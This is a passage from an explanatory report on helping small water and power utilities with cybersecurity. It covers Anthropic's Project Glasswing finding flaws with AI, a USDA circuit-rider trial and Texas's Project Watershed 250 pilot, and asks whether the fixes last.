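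By June, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used AI to find more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in its partners' software, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, including some in the water and power sectors. But ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that the bottleneck is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws. Small utilities may benefit if their suppliers fix products sooner, but they will still need someone to install the updates and to remove forgotten modems, which updates can't do.

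The evidence best supports the programmes that offer the most hands-on help. In 2025, the US Department of Agriculture finished a year-long trial that added cybersecurity to its "circuit rider" scheme, in which advisers travel between rural utilities. FDD reports that the advisers completed 24 full assessments and contacted utilities nearly 300 times. It also reports that utilities were most willing to take part when advisers helped in person and used plain language. The House and Senate versions of the Farm Bill now provide for dedicated cybersecurity teams of this kind.

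Project Watershed 250 also promises hands-on repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, but it relies partly on donated private help. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether small utilities can maintain the improvements after the experts leave. The organisers could return a year later to check whether the controllers are still offline, only current staff have working passwords, and someone still responds to alarms.
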